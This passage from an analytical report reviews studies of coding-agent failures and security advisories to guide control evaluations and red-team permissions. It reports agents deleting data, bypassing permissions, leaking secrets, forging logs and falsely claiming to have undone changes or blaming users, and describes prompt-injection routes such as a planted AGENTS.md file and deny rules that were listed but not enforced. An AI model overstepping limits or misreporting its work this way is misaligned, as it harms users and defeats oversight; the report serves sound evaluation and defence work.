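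The three models therefore made more than 98% of the exclusions. The researchers designed the filter to avoid false alarms rather than to catch every incident, and they acknowledge that it may have dropped incidents described in little detail.

To label the failures, the first author drafted categories from earlier research and a sample of 118 issues, then trained the annotators on another 100. The annotators next worked alone on sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

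κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement. The scores show that the annotators had learned to apply the categories as the first author did. They cover only 69 issues and don't measure whether the users' accounts were accurate.

### What the reports describe

| What the agent did | Issues | Share of the 547 |
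|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access rule or permission | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed to have done something, without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 9.7% |
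| Presented flawed or unverified work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

These rows add up to 777 because an issue can have several labels. The paper adds the 86 unsupported claims, 53 forgeries and 50 false assurances and reports 189 incidents, but this counts any issue with two or more of these labels more than once, so 189 is an upper limit. The paper also separately coded what agents did during each type of task. That coding has 60 forgeries for bug fixing alone, more than the 53 counted here, so the two sets of figures evidently can't be combined.

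The 100 authorization bypasses are the closest match to the flaws in the advisories. In one, the agent left its assigned folder, changed source files in a separate repository and, according to the user's title for the report, denied having done it. A bypass can come from a faulty harness or from a model that ignores its limits, and users rarely publish the execution records needed to tell which. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to determine the cause for 15 issues and attributed nine failures to the model and six to the software around it. The cause matters for a control evaluation because any model could exploit a gap in the harness, while a model's tendency to ignore its limits may disappear with the next version.

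The researchers rated 176 failures as high severity and 150 as critical, 326 in total. Their five-point scale was inspired by CVSS but measures damage that has already happened and the effort needed to repair it. The critical rating covers a wide range of damage. In one critical failure, Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer received a bill for about $2,400. That is painful for a small team, but far less severe than the catastrophic outcomes that control evaluations are mainly meant to rule out.

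More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration. The paper concludes that severe damage increases with an agent's power to change things. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. Failures were rated high or critical in 65.1% of bug-fixing cases and 68.4% of setup cases, compared with 59.6% of all cases. Bug fixing may also account for many of the failures simply because people ask agents to do it more often than anything else.

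### Three incidents

In September 2025, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code and leaving all existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it worked on the hosting platform. This crashed the service, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version.

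In the second incident, a user asked Claude Code to find out why part of a web service was rejecting requests with an authorization error. Instead of asking for a test credential, the agent searched the user's machine, found a file of production secrets and used them in a request. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the secrets as having leaked to external logs. According to the title of the original issue, they reached Anthropic's own servers, which receive any text a hosted model reads. The early Claude Code flaw with the overly broad allowlist depended on a prompt injection, but this leak followed from an ordinary request.

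In the third, a user told the agent to keep the existing design of a data-collection component. The agent rewrote it, and the new code crashed. The agent then gave a false version history that put the blame elsewhere. Later in the session it wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it."

That sentence is weak evidence of motive, even though it reads like a confession. When an angry user asks a model to explain itself, the model produces a plausible explanation, and nothing in the report connects that explanation to the cause of the earlier behavior. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that they use "deception" and "fabrication" for observable patterns in the output, "not claims about the model's internal intent". The label requires only a claim that the evidence does not support, so it would cover both an agent that lost track of whether it had reversed a change and one that was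 hiding the change.

The researchers do not always keep to their own caveat. Elsewhere they write that agents "actively manipulate the environment to feign task completion", which implies a purpose.

Some design choices in a control evaluation don't depend on whether the agent meant to deceive. If the hospital's reviewer relies on the agent's summary of its work, a false summary misleads the reviewer either way. Evaluators can therefore cite these reports when they let a red team submit false summaries. The reports are a poor guide to how convincing such summaries could be, because they cover only the ones that users saw through.

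### Rules that only looked enforced

A broken rule is easier to interpret when we know what was supposed to enforce it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined what was supposed to enforce the rules in 30 episodes from the issue pages of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each episode had to include a stated goal, an expected limit and an action or change with real consequences.

| Why the limit failed | Episodes |
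|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 |
| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |
| The user understood an enforced control correctly, and it did not hold | 3 |

Only the last group consists of defects in the narrow sense. In one case, a developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from running certain commands, including any that deleted a Git branch. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the failure and found that the tool loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands.

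The most common problem was less visible. A Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project's subfolders, which the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one tool. In the mode the user had chosen, Claude Code told the agent to prefer shell commands, so the agent edited files without receiving the rules. It corrupted a file, and the damage reached the backups before the user noticed.

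In a simpler failure of written instructions, a Claude Code agent tried to move some folders but could not because the destination was not empty. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories. The agent had used a reversible method earlier in the same session.

Users were also slow to notice problems. None of the 30 reports describes someone spotting the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Intervening fully contained the problem in six episodes. In one of the others, a user typed "STOP" and the agent stopped editing, but it then reversed its changes without checking for the user's unsaved work.

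Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, with an AI assistant proposing candidate codes, so the proportions may not hold for other failures. The classification is still useful. If the hospital has told its agent in writing to leave the patient register alone, a red team playing a hostile agent should be free to ignore that instruction, since nothing enforces it. If the hospital uses a deny rule instead, the evaluators need to check that the installed version actually blocks the action, because in Gemini CLI a rule could be listed as active without being enforced.

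### What the 547 reports cannot measure

People file an issue when something has annoyed them enough to write it up, so issue pages favor severe and visible failures, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge. Users often leave out the exact prompt, sometimes for privacy, which makes it hard to judge whether an agent ignored a clear instruction or misread a vague one. Yan found one hard-to-judge case in which Gemini CLI deleted thousands of current notes. The user had asked it to leave recent files alone and show a list first, but the request had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it could be read another way.

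The choice of repositories also affected the results. The researchers started with 19 systems and excluded six agent frameworks because their issue pages were mostly about interface bugs, local errors and API problems. That makes sense in a study of how models fail, but it removes software where harness faults may be more common. A few active repositories supplied most of the remaining incidents, and all 19 issues the paper cites as examples are from Claude Code's page. The researchers attribute this concentration to the popularity of such tools and the activity on their issue pages, so it should not count against Claude Code in a comparison.

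The largest gap is that nobody has published how many sessions went well. As with CVE counts, the rate of failure cannot be calculated without a total, and the researchers say their data cannot be used to estimate how likely a given task is to go wrong.

The counts are also a poor guide to current models, because the paper's monthly figures end in January 2026 and several of its main examples date from 2025. But the problem has continued. The AI Incident Database lists a report that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, deleted files belonging to the founder of an AI startup. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, lists 59 with an attacker for January to October 2026, compared with 50 for 2025. Incidents without an attacker increased much more, from 13 to 77. Greater use of agents or greater interest in reporting their mistakes could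 explain much of the increase.

### 3,864 bugs, most of them ordinary

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) looked at bugs in general rather than searching for safety failures. It used closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI up to December 12, 2025. Removing duplicates, obsolete reports and user errors left 3,864 bugs, 2,343 of them in Claude Code. Agreement in the manual check was 0.82 (kappa).

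| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A feature did not work | 2,587 | 67.0% |
| Usability and interface | 690 | 17.9% |
| Compatibility with the user's system | 294 | 7.6% |
| Performance | 227 | 5.9% |
| Security | 66 | 1.7% |

The most common causes were errors in connecting to other services (21.4%) and in configuration (15.9%). The model's logic and behavior caused 385 bugs (10.0%), including 145 in which the model did not follow explicit instructions.

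Some bugs outside the 66 security bugs are also relevant to control. Zhang and colleagues sorted the bugs by symptom. In 38, the agent made changes the user had not requested. In 41, an action took place silently or without authorization, and in 45, the tool reported an action that had not happened. Each bug has only one symptom, so these add up to 124 bugs, or 3.2% of the total. Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues they collected. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the first percentage is of closed, verified bugs and the second is of every issue retrieved. Both studies draw on Claude Code's page during 2025, so some incidents may appear in both.

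Two of the study's choices lower the count. Zhang and colleagues generally don't treat a model's one-off mistakes as bugs, although consistent mistakes can qualify. If an agent ignored a deny instruction once in a hundred sessions, that might not count as a bug, even though the rate would worry anyone responsible for a patient register. The study also covers only closed reports, so it leaves out unresolved complaints.

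They suspect a further bias in user reports, because developers complain when a failure stops their work but often tolerate or correct poor output that doesn't. This fits Al Hasan and Biswas's concern that visible failures are overrepresented. The cloud database that cost $2,400 went unnoticed for six months, until the bill arrived.

### Tests that count the successes too

Unlike user bug reports, controlled tests can show how often agents fail, because the total number of attempts is known. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 operations tasks based on documented incidents, known flaws or the behavior of real tools. The study was motivated in part by an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state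 the action, how precisely they identify the target and how far a mistake would spread, while the environment and the correct action stay the same.

The researchers ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents worked in isolated containers and did not have to ask for approval. A script checked what had changed during each run against a list of what the agent should and should not have changed. Depending on the combination, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong target or went further than necessary.

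These rates are far too high to apply to everyday work, because nearly all the wordings are deliberately vague. Ji and colleagues' findings on why agents overstepped are more informative. Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was unclear. They were almost as willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems.

Turning off approval may be more realistic than it sounds, because Claude Code's users, like OpenClaw's, seldom block the agent. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission requests, although most of those requests may well have been harmless.

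*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also measured smaller oversteps. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks and disturbed the environment in up to 53% of cases on system tasks. These are the worst results, not averages, and the categories include fairly harmless acts such as installing an unrequested package. Agents often still completed the assigned task, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the overstep.

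Logs of real work would be the best source for estimating how often agents overstep. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including uneventful ones. However, it counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, so its failure count leaves out any overstep that the developer missed or tolerated.

A reliable rate would matter more for testing a monitor than for deciding what a red team should be allowed to do. If ordinary agents often change files outside their task, a monitor that flags every such change will raise many false alarms, and a hostile agent's changes would be easier to overlook among them. The rate would not directly determine the red team's permissions, because a hostile agent could deliberately do what a well-meaning one does by accident.

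## Which kinds of flaw recur and which have been attacked

Evaluators testing a product that nobody has examined closely need to know which kinds of flaw recur in unrelated products. Narrowing these to the flaws that attackers have used could mislead them, because records of real attacks mostly describe criminals, who start from a different position than an AI agent does.

### Five sets of records compared

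The table sorts records from the five sets into six kinds of flaw. The numbers are counts in each source's own units, and a dash means the source has no matching category.

| Kind of flaw | Claude Code (30 advisories) | Several coding agents (81 reports to vendors) | MCP software (24 CVE records) | OpenClaw (470 advisories) | User bug reports (547 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input reaching a command or file path | 3 | 42 | 16 | At least 16 | – |
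| Command approval that misreads commands | 9 | 26 | 0 | 77 | Some of 100 |
| Settings or plugins trusted too early | 8 | – | 1 | 28 | – |
| Weak confinement | 3 | 13 | – | 39 | Some of the same 100 |
| Weak authentication | 5 | – | 4 | At least 23 | – |
| Prompt injection | 0 (but 9 mention it as a way in) | – | 0 | 11 | Excluded |

Some of these matches are loose. For example, the five Claude Code advisories under weak authentication also cover eavesdroppers and malicious web pages. A dash doesn't mean the flaw is absent, since Manifold Security found that seven coding agents trusted project settings too early.

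Two of the OpenClaw figures date from February, because Suwansathit and colleagues did not break down the April advisories as finely. Of the 16 flaws under unchecked input, eight let a path lead outside its permitted folder and eight let outside text get into files that tell the operating system what to run. The 23 under weak authentication are the messaging flaws in which OpenClaw trusted a changeable name or failed to verify a notice.

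### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

He and colleagues sorted the MCP records by type of weakness, Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's advisories by component, and Al Hasan and Biswas sorted bug reports by what the agent did. The same flaw can therefore have three unrelated labels. For example, the argument flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which let an attacker overwrite files, is labeled command injection in the MCP dataset. Under OpenClaw's scheme, it would probably be a problem with running tool calls. It would appear in the bug reports only after an agent had overwritten somebody's files, and it would be labeled destroyed data.

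The word "injection" can also refer to flaws in different software. Al Hasan and Biswas group together 41 issues in which the agent wrote insecure code, including database queries open to SQL injection. Those flaws are in the user's new software, not in the agent, so adding them to the seven command injections in MCP software would produce a meaningless total.

The five sets contain 1,152 items, and 88% of those come from OpenClaw or from user bug reports, so a pooled percentage would mostly describe these two sources. It would also count some flaws twice, because at least some of the Claude Code flaws from the Black Hat talk are presumably also on Anthropic's own list.

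Translating everything into one vocabulary only partly solves the problem. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* assigned CWE labels to complaints about OpenClaw in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. The labels make it easier to spot the same weakness in both places, but they do not capture how ordinary weaknesses combine with an agent's memory, tools and credentials, so the researchers had to analyze that separately.

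### Recurrences that survive the different labels

The recurring flaw with the most support is a file path check that fails to establish which file the program will reach. It appears in Claude Code, Cursor, Anthropic's Git server and OpenClaw, which sometimes checked a path before following the links in it. One user bug report describes an agent leaving its authorized folder in a similar way during ordinary work. The people who recorded these cases used different methods and filed them under file rules, path traversal, tool calls and authorization bypass. They still described much the same mechanism, so the pattern can't be a product of the labels.

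Approval checks that misread commands also recur, in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenClaw. The count for MCP software is zero, probably because an MCP server usually leaves approval to the application that connects to it. The seven command injections in MCP software are a different kind of flaw, in which the software passed text along without properly checking it.

The MCP dataset has no category for premature trust in settings, so a reader who checks only the labels could easily miss it. The dataset includes a flaw in Dive, a desktop application that manages connections to MCP servers. A malicious link could add a server to Dive's configuration without enough confirmation from the user, and version 0.13.0 fixed this by requiring stronger confirmation. He and colleagues list the flaw as unauthorized access, but it closely resembles the trust flaws in Claude Code.

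Another of their records, on Orval, could fit in either of two rows. Orval generates code from descriptions of online services, and it copied text from those descriptions into the code without neutralizing it. The flaw is both unchecked input and misplaced trust in a file that often comes from a third party.

How common weak confinement appears depends heavily on how the flaws are labeled. The Black Hat researchers put 13 of their 81 reports (16%) in the sandbox class, but they say most of the other 68 flaws were also sandbox escapes. Counting those would bring the share to well over half.

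Weak authentication is more common in OpenClaw than in terminal coding agents because OpenClaw has to work out who sent each message it receives, while a coding agent in a terminal mostly takes instructions from the person at the keyboard. Differences in labeling do not explain this gap, so an evaluator should expect authentication flaws mainly in agents that accept connections or messages from other people.

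### Why so few advisories are about prompt injection

Prompt injection is not a category in the dataset from He and colleagues, and it accounts for few of OpenClaw's advisories, although He and colleagues point out that public discussion of MCP security has centered on risks such as this one.

One likely reason is that an advisory describes a flaw, and prompt injection is often the way to reach it. An attacker could exploit Anthropic's Git server by using prompt injection to influence what the agent sent it, but the fix was in how the server handled its input, so the published record is about input handling. The same applies to the nine Claude Code advisories that mention untrusted content in the model's context.

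Sorting advisories by component hides further cases of prompt injection. One OpenClaw advisory counts as a messaging flaw, although it involved unfiltered Slack event data that gave outsiders a way to attempt prompt injection.

Vendors also reject some reports because they consider the behavior intended. *Takedown* (2025) reported 15 issues in coding agents, of which two were duplicates and two led to fixes with CVE numbers. Vendors declined to fix some of the others, largely because the attacks began with something the user did, such as asking the agent to search the web or download a project. But these are among the most common uses of a coding agent, and any of them can expose the agent to injected instructions.

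Prompt injection seems to get its own advisory when developers can identify a specific route and close it. Four of OpenClaw's advisories cover such routes. Outside text reached the model through Slack channel descriptions, error-log headers, link names and folder names. The developers had treated all four as information and not considered that someone might write instructions in them.

Prompt injection is absent from the bug reports because Al Hasan and Biswas studied harm during ordinary use, which put attacks outside their scope.

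### Langflow's flaws and the attacks on them

Langflow, IBM's framework for building agents with little code, has a long record of both discovered flaws and attacks that used them. On October 28, 2026, IBM published a bulletin about four flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that two of them scored 9.8 and that attackers could exploit both without an account. One was faulty authentication that let an attacker get around security checks, and the other let an attacker run code on the server.

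An attacker needed an account to exploit the remaining two. In one, scored 8.8, a user could get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands. The other, scored 6.5, was inadequate protection of stored credentials. IBM offered no workaround. Version 1.13.0 fixed the two critical flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

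That version soon needed a fix too. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on December 3, describes a flaw in every Langflow version through 1.13.0. The storage for users and the storage for workflows could end up with the same name, so someone with an account could read or change data they shouldn't have had access to.

A score of 9.8 means that an attack would be easy and damaging, but it does not show that anyone has carried one out. For that, the usual source is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. At least three earlier Langflow flaws are in it:

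- CVE-2026-33017 let people build public workflows without logging in, which allowed them to inject code. CISA added it on March 25, 2026, according to GCVE (2026).
- CVE-2025-34291 combined overly permissive rules for requests from other websites with a weakness in how Langflow handled login cookies. An attacker could take over an account and then run code. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* dates its addition to May 21, 2026.
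- CVE-2026-55255 let someone with an account run another user's workflow by supplying its identifier. The vendor scored it 9.9, according to Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)*.

Catalogue entries give little detail about the attacks. The entry for CVE-2026-33017 confirms successful exploitation and lists its use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, but it omits the number of victims and the attackers' goals.

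The catalogue is also incomplete. VulnCheck keeps a broader list and runs real but deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes attacks on these machines through two more Langflow flaws, neither of which CISA had listed. The attackers collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other systems. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by September 1 hackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw, which let them run code without an account.

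### Attacks on other AI tools

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI products. These products include OpenClaw, the workflow tools n8n, Dify and Flowise, and MCPJam Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. VulnCheck does not name Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI. RadicalNotion.AI's 34 Claude Code entries were also absent from CISA's catalogue.

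Known exploitation is rare for software of every kind, so an empty result in CISA's catalogue does not show that flaws in coding agents are hard to exploit. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, citing VulnCheck. If that rate applied to Claude Code, the expected number of exploited flaws among its 34 entries would be about 0.5, and the chance of finding none would be 62%. CISA's catalogue is narrower than VulnCheck's list, so finding none there is even less surprising.

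The 1.4% is not quite the share of flaws that attackers eventually exploit. VulnCheck calculates it as

ratio = flaws with first evidence of exploitation in a period / CVE entries published in that period

Evidence of exploitation first appeared for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of new CVE entries in the same period, which implies about 35,000 new entries. The two groups only partly overlap, because 148 of the 495 flaws had CVE entries that were more than a year old when the evidence appeared. Some of the 35,000 new entries will also be counted as exploited in later periods.

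The ratio can also fall without any decline in attacks. It was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, while CVE entries rose by 45%. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws recorded in 2026 to searches that used AI. Much of the drop therefore comes from an increase in the number of flaws found.

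### A planted instruction file

One attack from October 2026 involved no recorded flaw. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a text file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name when they start work in a folder and follow them as instructions. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring software, says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

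This is good evidence that somebody has tried to attack a coding agent through an instruction file, and that an agent began to comply. But the evidence comes from a single machine, and nobody knows how the file got there, as David (2026) also notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Forever Security argues that a website could have saved it without the user clicking anything. The company reproduced such an attack on Codex and Claude Code, but that does not establish what happened to the customer. David advises people never to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

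The company's estimate of how many people are exposed is unclear. In its summary for managers, it reports that about half of companies have employees who run coding agents. In its technical summary, it reports that about half of customers run one inside the Downloads folder. Only the second figure would indicate exposure to this attack.

Forever Security sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. The case will therefore probably never get a CVE number or be listed in CISA's catalogue. An evaluator who looked only at known exploited flaws would miss this real attempt at prompt injection, the kind of attack advisories cover least.

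### Why criminals are a poor guide to what an agent would use

None of the attacks described above depended on a misread command or a sandbox escape. A hostile coding agent could use those flaws most directly because it already runs code inside the sandbox, but they are less useful to a criminal, who has to get in first. A Langflow flaw that requires no account gives the criminal a way in, but is of little use to an agent that already has an account.

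Criminals also tend to choose common, profitable targets. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, largely WordPress plugins. An agent in a hospital could target only the software installed there, however rare it was elsewhere, and might have no reason to mine cryptocurrency.

The evidence of exploitation is skewed in the same direction. Patchstack, which specializes in WordPress plugins, was most often the first to report an exploited flaw, and VulnCheck's decoys are computers that attackers can find online. Neither would detect an attack that began when a developer opened a malicious project on a laptop.

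Records of criminal attacks are more useful for what happened after the break-in than for the break-in itself. The Langflow attackers collected credentials and tried to reach other systems, and a hostile agent might well do both. An evaluator could cite those attacks as a precedent for letting a red team use credentials it finds, even if the test has no flaw like the one that let the criminals in.

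A hostile agent might not need a flaw. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off command approval for their agents, on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary, nothing of value was lost, and the organization did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But the controls did not distinguish temporary tables from critical ones, so a hostile agent could have deleted a critical table without exploiting anything.

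## What the public record leaves out

The comparison counts only flaws that someone looked for, found, reported and got published. In "Buying Into the Bias", a talk at the 2013 Black Hat conference, Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation described four biases that distort vulnerability statistics. Researchers choose which products to examine (selection bias), and vendors, finders and databases choose what to publish (publication bias). Databases also differ on whether related problems make one entry or several (abstraction bias), and people make errors when they analyze or score a flaw (measurement bias). The records for AI agents have all four biases, which don't all skew the numbers in the same direction.

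### A critical flaw fixed without notice

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from Anomaly with over 218,000 GitHub stars. On October 19, 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in how it signed users in to remote MCP servers. During sign-in, the server supplies a web address, which OpenCode opens in a browser. On Windows, OpenCode passed the address to a helper package that built a shell command around it without escaping the parts the shell would interpret. A malicious server could therefore run code on the developer's machine. The helper package's developers had learned of the risk in 2023 and later fixed it, but OpenCode still used an older version.

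Pillar reported the flaw privately on August 29, and Anomaly fixed it on September 28 by updating the package. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that Anomaly labeled the public code change a refactor, a cleanup that should not change what the software does. The release notes did not mention a security flaw. Anomaly published no advisory and requested no CVE number, so scanners that compare installed software with published records will not warn anyone still running the affected versions.

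Anomaly's reply is known only through Pillar. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly's published security policy also excludes servers that users configure themselves. Cursor first rejected the DuneSlide reports on similar grounds. The weakness in this position is that a server can be safe when the user adds it and become malicious later, for instance after its domain changes hands.

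Anomaly publishes advisories for other flaws that let attackers run code, including one it fixed in August, so it isn't secretive in general. But this flaw got no CVE number, although a nearly identical one in the connection tool mcp-remote got one in 2025. Silent fixes leave flaws out of the record, and probably a larger share of those that vendors blame on a user's choices, so connections to outside services will look safer than they are.

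### Software that outsiders cannot inspect

Vendors publish advisories mainly to tell customers which version to install. The provider of a hosted service runs the only version and can fix it for everyone at once, so it has less reason to publish anything. OpenAI's policy of generally not assigning identifiers to flaws on its own servers follows this logic.

OpenCode's Console, a hosted service that lets teams share access to AI models through centrally managed keys, also had a failure of this kind. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenCode confirmed a breach that might have exposed users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini. Eilon Cohen, Pillar's head of security research, told Poireault that the intruders had reached a legacy system behind the service and that the breach was unrelated to the sign-in flaw.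 The public learned of the Console's weakness because someone had exploited it. If OpenCode's staff had found it first, they could have repaired the server without anyone outside knowing. Advisory counts therefore understate flaws in hosted agents and in the services that store their credentials.

AI companies also build agents and harnesses for their own staff, and they publish no advisories for these tools because there are no outside customers to warn. The nearest public substitute is the advisories for a commercial product such as Claude Code, but an internal tool may have looser permissions and access to things no customer has, such as training runs. A hospital whose own programmers wrote the harness for its agent would have the same problem. An evaluator who took the absence of advisories as evidence of security would give the red team too few affordances.

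Open-source software has the opposite problem, because anyone can read the code and check whether a fix is complete. Pillar could point to the exact change in OpenCode, whereas Check Point had to test Cursor's new version to confirm that it contained a fix. Of the 35,774 reviewed GitHub advisories that Segal and colleagues collected, 31,343 (88%) led to a GitHub repository. The share is high partly because GitHub reviews advisories for packages that developers build into other software. Still, researchers who rely on this database will see far more flaws in open-source agents than in closed ones of the same quality.

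### Popular products and paid searches

Reporting a flaw in a famous product brings the finder more readers and, if the finder is a security company, more customers. Three unrelated groups reported the same Git flaw in Codex to OpenAI, while an obscure agent may never get one careful review. Segal and colleagues linked advisories to 7,647 available repositories. The average was about four advisories per repository, but most had only one, and OpenClaw had 629.

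OpenClaw's advisory total also depends on how willing its maintainers are to publish. Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2026) praises the project for "properly documenting all of their issues". "All" somewhat overstates it, since the maintainers closed many reports as invalid, but a vendor that published less would look safer without being safer. Scrutiny also gets flaws fixed, so after a year of heavy scrutiny, OpenClaw could have the longest list of advisories but fewer easy flaws left than an agent nobody has examined.

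Bounties also influence which flaws researchers look for. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received about $50,000 for a project that produced 81 reports, or roughly $600 per report. At that price, it makes sense to look for flaws that are quick to demonstrate and that the vendor is likely to accept. Intermittent failures take far longer to document. The record will therefore overrepresent flaws that work every time compared with those that appear occasionally.

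### Scores for a typical installation

The person scoring a flaw usually doesn't know who will run the software or what the software will have access to. For this reason, gregkh considers severity "hard, if not impossible, to properly judge" and recommends reporting everything.

Pillar proposed a score of 9.8 for the OpenCode flaw. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw can score that high only if exploiting it requires no user interaction. But The Hacker News notes that the attack works only when a developer starts the sign-in through a server they have already added. If the sign-in counts as user interaction, the score falls to 8.8. If the hospital's agent runs on Linux, the flaw does not affect it.

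A severity score can also be too low for a particular installation. Anthropic rated the failures of Claude Code's deny rules as low severity, which may be reasonable for most users. For a hospital that relies on a deny rule to protect its patient register, the same failure would be among the most serious. An evaluator who kept only advisories with high scores would discard it.

### Entries that NIST no longer analyzes

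The National Vulnerability Database used to correct for some of this by adding its own analysis to each entry. NIST fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up, although it analyzed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Even at that pace, it would analyze fewer than half of the entries that appeared in 2026.

When NIST changed its rules in April 2026, it moved its backlog of entries from before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled". New entries that don't meet its priority criteria stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST concedes that some of these could have a high impact, and anyone can request an analysis by email. NIST also now rechecks an analyzed entry only if it knows of a later edit that materially affects its own data, rather than after every edit.

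Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists critical software and software that the US government uses among NIST's priorities for enrichment. A hobbyist's MCP server will rarely qualify. NIST has always put flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities first, so those were never part of the backlog. The best independent analysis therefore covers widely used software and flaws that criminals have already exploited. A survey that selects entries by NIST's score or weakness label would miss many agent tools, and researchers could easily mistake a missing score for a low one.

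Both agencies are trying to improve the data. NIST asked in August for public input on modernizing the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and CISA set out in September a framework for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### More than 100,000 recorded flaws in 2026

By the afternoon of November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026. KIberblick compares this with CVE.ICU's tally, which stood at 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts far exceed the mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year that Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites. Zero Day Clock, another scoreboard, showed 57,883 at the end of August, which implies that about 40,000 more entries appeared in the next eleven weeks.

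VulnCheck considers AI-assisted searching the main cause, but it attributes only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic, which runs a program for finding flaws called Glasswing. Most of the AI-assisted finds must therefore come from other researchers and companies.

A rising count doesn't have to mean that software is getting worse, because it combines two quantities:

recorded flaws = flaws present × share that people find and record

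The number of recorded flaws could double even if software improved. If the number of flaws present stayed the same, the count would double once people found and recorded twice as large a share of them. With 20% fewer flaws present, that share would need to be 2.5 times as large, which is plausible when searching with AI takes much less effort.

Changes in record-keeping raise the count too. Epoch AI cites Linux, whose developers gained the right to assign CVE numbers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes they had copied into older versions. GitHub and VulnCheck have added old records to their catalogues, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

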